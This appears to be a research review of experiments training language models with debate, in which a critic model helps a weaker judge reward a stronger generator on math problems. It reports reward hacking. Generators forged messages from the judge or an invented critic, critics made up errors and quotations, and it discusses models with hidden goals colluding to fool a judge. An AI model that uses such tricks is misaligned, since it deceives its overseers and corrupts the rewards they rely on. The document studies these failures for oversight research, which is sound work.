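A project that Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent with their own used reinforcement learning and measured the generator's answers. Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct played generator and critic, and the weaker Llama 3.1 8B was the main judge. The problems came from the harder levels of MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. The researchers compared four training runs:

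- RLVR, which they expected to set the upper limit.
- Consultancy, in which the judge saw only the generator's solution. They expected this to set the lower limit.
- A short debate, with a solution and one critique.
- A longer debate, in which the generator replied to the critique and the critic then made a final statement.

The generator improved in all four runs. With the Llama judge, both debates finished between consultancy and RLVR. When Qwen was also the judge, the four runs were hard to tell apart. That judge could already recognize nearly all the correct solutions, so a critic could help little. This matches the finding in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the critic needs to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The results are preliminary, since each run used a single random seed and the researchers had put more work into the debate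 prompts than into the consultancy prompts.

The generator's answers improved, but the judge became less accurate. In the longer debate, the Llama judge's accuracy dropped sharply after about 50 training steps, mostly because it rejected more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, for instance by insisting that the solution fell short of a complete proof. It often agreed at first that a solution looked correct, then called it wrong in its final statement. The Qwen judge also began rejecting more correct solutions, though more slowly.

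The rules encouraged this behavior. The critic earned reward only by persuading the judge to reject the solution, so it gained nothing by being honest about a correct one. It also had the last word in both debates, so the generator could not answer a final accusation. The rules could penalize the critic when the generator shows that an objection is unfounded, or have the players write their final statements simultaneously, but the critic might then learn subtler tricks.

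The generator could keep improving because training compared each solution with seven others to the same problem. If the critic is equally harsh toward all eight, every reward falls but the differences between the rewards remain. But the generator has no differences to learn from if the judge rejects every solution.

### Training against a frozen judge

Kenton and colleagues (August 2026) trained more capable models on harder problems, similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high school students. The generator was comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. The judge alone could solve about two thirds of the problems. The generator initially solved slightly fewer than that but soon surpassed the judge.

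One model played both generator and critic, using the same weights but different prompts. It could reason privately before writing in either role. A debate went as follows:

1. The generator writes a solution.
2. The critic writes a critique of up to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. It loses reward if it goes over the limit.
3. The judge reads the solution and the critique and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
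4. The generator receives r, the share of votes in its favor, and the critic receives 1 − r.

If six of the eight votes favor the generator, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. The rewards always add up to 1, so the incentives are the same as in a zero-sum game.

The researchers trained one turn at a time. To train the critic, for example, they kept a single solution fixed, sampled several critiques of it and compared their rewards. If the solution had varied, a critic could have gotten credit just because it happened to face a bad one. Roughly half of each batch trained the generator and half trained the critic.

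The table shows the highest accuracy that the generator reached on problems outside the training data.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge reading the solution alone | 72.6 |
| Judge reading a debate | 74.7 |
| Correct answers (RLVR) | 77.3 |

Debate therefore closed 45 percent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 0.45

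The researchers calculated a 99.87 percent probability that debate had a higher peak than the other method that used the judge. They acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The 45 percent figure is also uncertain because it depends on a single RLVR run.

After accuracy peaked, the generator trained without a critic kept gaining reward while its accuracy fell. With debate, accuracy leveled off near its highest value. This stability is more useful than two extra points of accuracy at the peak, because a developer who doesn't know the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

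### How the judge held up

Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 when every verdict is correct and 0 when the verdicts have no relation to correctness. If t is the share of right answers that the judge accepts and f the share of wrong ones, it can be written as

MCC = (t − f) × √(p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)))

Here p is the share of answers that are correct, and q is the share the judge accepts. MCC fell steadily when the judge read only the solutions but stayed stable for much longer with debate.

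Without a critic, the generator learned to write messages that pretended to come from the judge or an imaginary critic. About 90 percent of its solutions did this by 30 percent of the way through training, and almost all did by the 60 percent mark. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as it increasingly repeated the generator's reasoning without checking it.

In one of these problems, a boss places nine letters on a secretary's pile at different times of day, and the secretary always types the top letter. At lunch, a colleague knows only that letter 8 is finished and must count the possible orders in which the secretary will type the remaining letters. The generator's solution treated each of letters 1 to 7 as either finished or still on the pile, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities. It then added remarks from an invented critic who found no flaws.

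The judge accepted this answer, but the correct answer is 704. The generator's solution relied on the false assumption that letter 9 would always be the next one typed. The secretary may have finished it before lunch, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and summing k + 2 over every possible pile gives 704.

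With debate, the generator did not develop the same tricks, although it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The critic had the bad habits described earlier, but it could be very effective. In one minimization problem, the generator's answer required a cubic equation to have three positive solutions. The critic pointed out in fewer than 100 words that the equation has only one real solution at the claimed minimum, and the judge correctly rejected the answer.

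Gaming may spread so quickly because a weakness in the judge might be the same on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are often specific to a type of problem. RLVR improved results on the training problems much more than on new ones, especially when it used only a fifth of the training problems. Training with the judge produced a much smaller gap in reward between training problems and new ones. A few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could therefore teach the generator a trick that works almost everywhere.

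Simpler remedies did not work. When the judge chose the better of two solutions, the generator learned to game the judge even faster. Requiring solutions in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and made gaming worse. Debates with a frozen critic, or with draws allowed, did no better than training without a critic.

The frozen-critic result seems to conflict with Arcadia Alignment's finding that an ordinary critic was enough. A likely explanation is that reinforcement learning lets the generator learn to defeat a frozen critic, while best-of-n does not. But the frozen-critic runs were preliminary, and Kenton and colleagues give few details about them.

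### Weaker judges and misleading instructions

The extra computation in a longer debate is most useful when the judge cannot solve the problem alone. Kenton and colleagues tested this with their weakened judge, which gave only short replies without reasoning first. Its accuracy was lowest without a critic, higher with one critique, and highest when the generator could also reply to the critique. This three-turn debate brought its accuracy close to the normal judge's accuracy with one critique. The extra turn made no difference for the normal judge.

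In these debates, the critic's statements were often bad, and so were the generator's replies, which used capital letters and accused the critic of misconduct. Still, the replies made the judge pay more attention to the mathematics. The judge's reliability started lower than in normal debates but declined at a similar rate. The researchers suggest that the rate of decline may matter more for final accuracy than the starting level, although a less reliable judge slows training.

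In another test, the generator was instructed to solve each problem correctly in private and then submit a convincing wrong answer. It followed this instruction poorly at first and soon learned during training to ignore it, because right answers were easier to defend. Its peak accuracy was about as high as with normal instructions, both with and without debate, but debate again kept the judge more reliable.

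The researchers also told the critic to mislead the weaker judge. The critic invented arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge often believed it, yet the generator reached roughly its usual peak accuracy. This shows again that the generator can learn from rewards that are often wrong, as long as correct answers get higher rewards on average.

These are mild tests of misalignment, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. A model can easily abandon an instruction in its prompt when following it lowers its reward. A model with a hidden goal could answer correctly throughout training and still keep that goal. If the generator and the critic shared such a goal, they could also cooperate to fool the judge. The method therefore depends on starting with models that are not already inclined to do this.

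### Keeping the players balanced

The word limits were essential. In preliminary runs without them, the critic wrote much longer statements and won on almost every problem, and the generator's accuracy collapsed. The critic has a natural advantage because it can adapt its attack to a finished solution, while the generator has to write a solution that will survive any attack. Long critiques added to this advantage because the judge tended to favor longer text.

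Word limits of 50, 100 and 150 all led to similar peak accuracy. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, but the generator's accuracy stayed steady. Kenton and colleagues think that with current models, a critic will exploit the judge unless the rules restrain it. However, some real errors take more than 150 words to explain, so a word limit may let the generator make them without being penalized.

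Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defense attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They are therefore willing to let the critic lie, provided the generator's answers improve. This is reasonable if developers discard the critic after training. But in these experiments the generator and the critic shared their weights, so rewarding the critic for inventing quotations also trained the model that developers would deploy. The researchers saw no sign of invented quotations in the generator's solutions, but they did not test whether it became less honest on other tasks.

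A judge that is harder to exploit would reduce the need for limits. One option is a jury, which Carro and colleagues tested partly for this reason, but their debaters had not trained to exploit the judges.

### Telling progress from cycling

In self-play, a steady win rate is weak evidence of whether the players are improving. If the generator wins half its debates throughout training, both players may have stopped learning, or they may be improving at the same speed. They may also be cycling through the same strategies without lasting improvement, as often happens with GANs.

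*Cross-play* separates these cases by pairing checkpoints, which are versions of the players from different points in training. Kenton and colleagues paired each checkpoint with opponents from 5 percent of the run earlier and 5 percent later. Newer generators did better against a fixed critic until about 40 percent of the way through training, and newer critics did better against a fixed generator until about 25 percent. Neither improved consistently after those points. This fits the generator's accuracy, which also leveled off at around 40 percent.

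The researchers saw no clear cycling, but a slow cycle could go undetected in comparisons between neighboring checkpoints. In the made-up example below, the late generator beats the middle critic equally often whether the players are improving or cycling, and only the match against a much older critic shows the difference.

| Match | Generator's win rate if both players improve | Generator's win rate if they cycle |
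|---|---|---|
| Late generator, late critic | 50% | 50% |
| Late generator, middle critic | 60% | 60% |
| Late generator, early critic | 70% | 40% |

The 2024 experiment on reading questions used a full tournament between checkpoints. The final debater beat the one from before self-play training 82.5 percent of the time, which is good evidence of overall progress. A similar tournament would be useful for the 2026 results, especially for checkpoints from before and after the plateau.

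### Why the two projects saw different judge behavior

In both reinforcement learning projects from 2026, the generator's answers improved and the critic learned to make unfounded objections. The projects differed in how much these objections damaged the judge. Debate kept the judge reliable in one project, but the judge became much less accurate in the other.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the difficulty of the problems. Qwen could already solve most of the MATH problems, and they think this led the other researchers to limit its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. If most solutions are correct, a critic has few real errors to find and can't win often without inventing some. A short reasoning limit also makes errors harder to find.

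The restrictions on the critic and the strength of the judge are probably at least as important as the difficulty of the problems. In Kenton and colleagues' own experiments, with problems of the same difficulty, the critic dominated when they removed the word limits and made up quotations when they weakened the judge. The other project used a small judge, let the critic speak last, and allowed it up to 768 tokens at a time, several times the 150-word limit.

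The different measures may also explain part of the contrast. The other project reported the judge's plain accuracy, which falls a lot when a harsh critic makes the judge reject more answers, both right and wrong. In the example with 80 percent right answers, the harsh critic lowers the judge's accuracy from 80 to 50 percent but its MCC only from 0.33 to 0.25. The comparison would be much clearer if both projects reported t and f separately.

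### Costs and the limits of checkable tasks

Debate training takes longer than training against a judge alone. Kenton and colleagues lowered the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value to keep the two players stable, and only half of each batch improved the generator's solutions. Sharing weights between the roles may also cause them to interfere with each other, but separate models would need twice the memory.

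Small experiments can be fairly cheap. The project with Qwen and Llama cost about $250 for a run of 100 steps. Simulating training can cost more. Arcadia Alignment spent about $500 on each problem for roughly 52,500 solutions, critiques and rebuttals. Using very small models to save money is risky. Guan and Hou tested a 1-billion-parameter model and found that neither player learned much, although they do not think the model's size was the only reason.

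So far, researchers have been able to measure the generator's accuracy only on tasks with known answers, such as mathematics and programming, where developers could use RLVR instead. Debate would be more useful for tasks without an automatic check, such as open-ended research or writing maintainable code. On those tasks, the judge may find it harder to dismiss an unfounded objection, because no calculation would settle it.

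Math problems with known answers may, in one respect, make the judge's job harder than necessary. The judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiments had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. So even when the critic pointed out a real flaw, the judge might still have had to solve the problem itself. If the judge had to decide only whether the reasoning was sound, one confirmed flaw would be enough to reject the solution.

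To test debate on tasks without known answers, Kenton and colleagues suggest training with small models, then evaluating the results with a more powerful model that was kept out of training. This would show whether the generator had learned to exploit weaknesses specific to the small judge. It would not reveal tricks that fool both models, so people would still need to examine some answers carefully.
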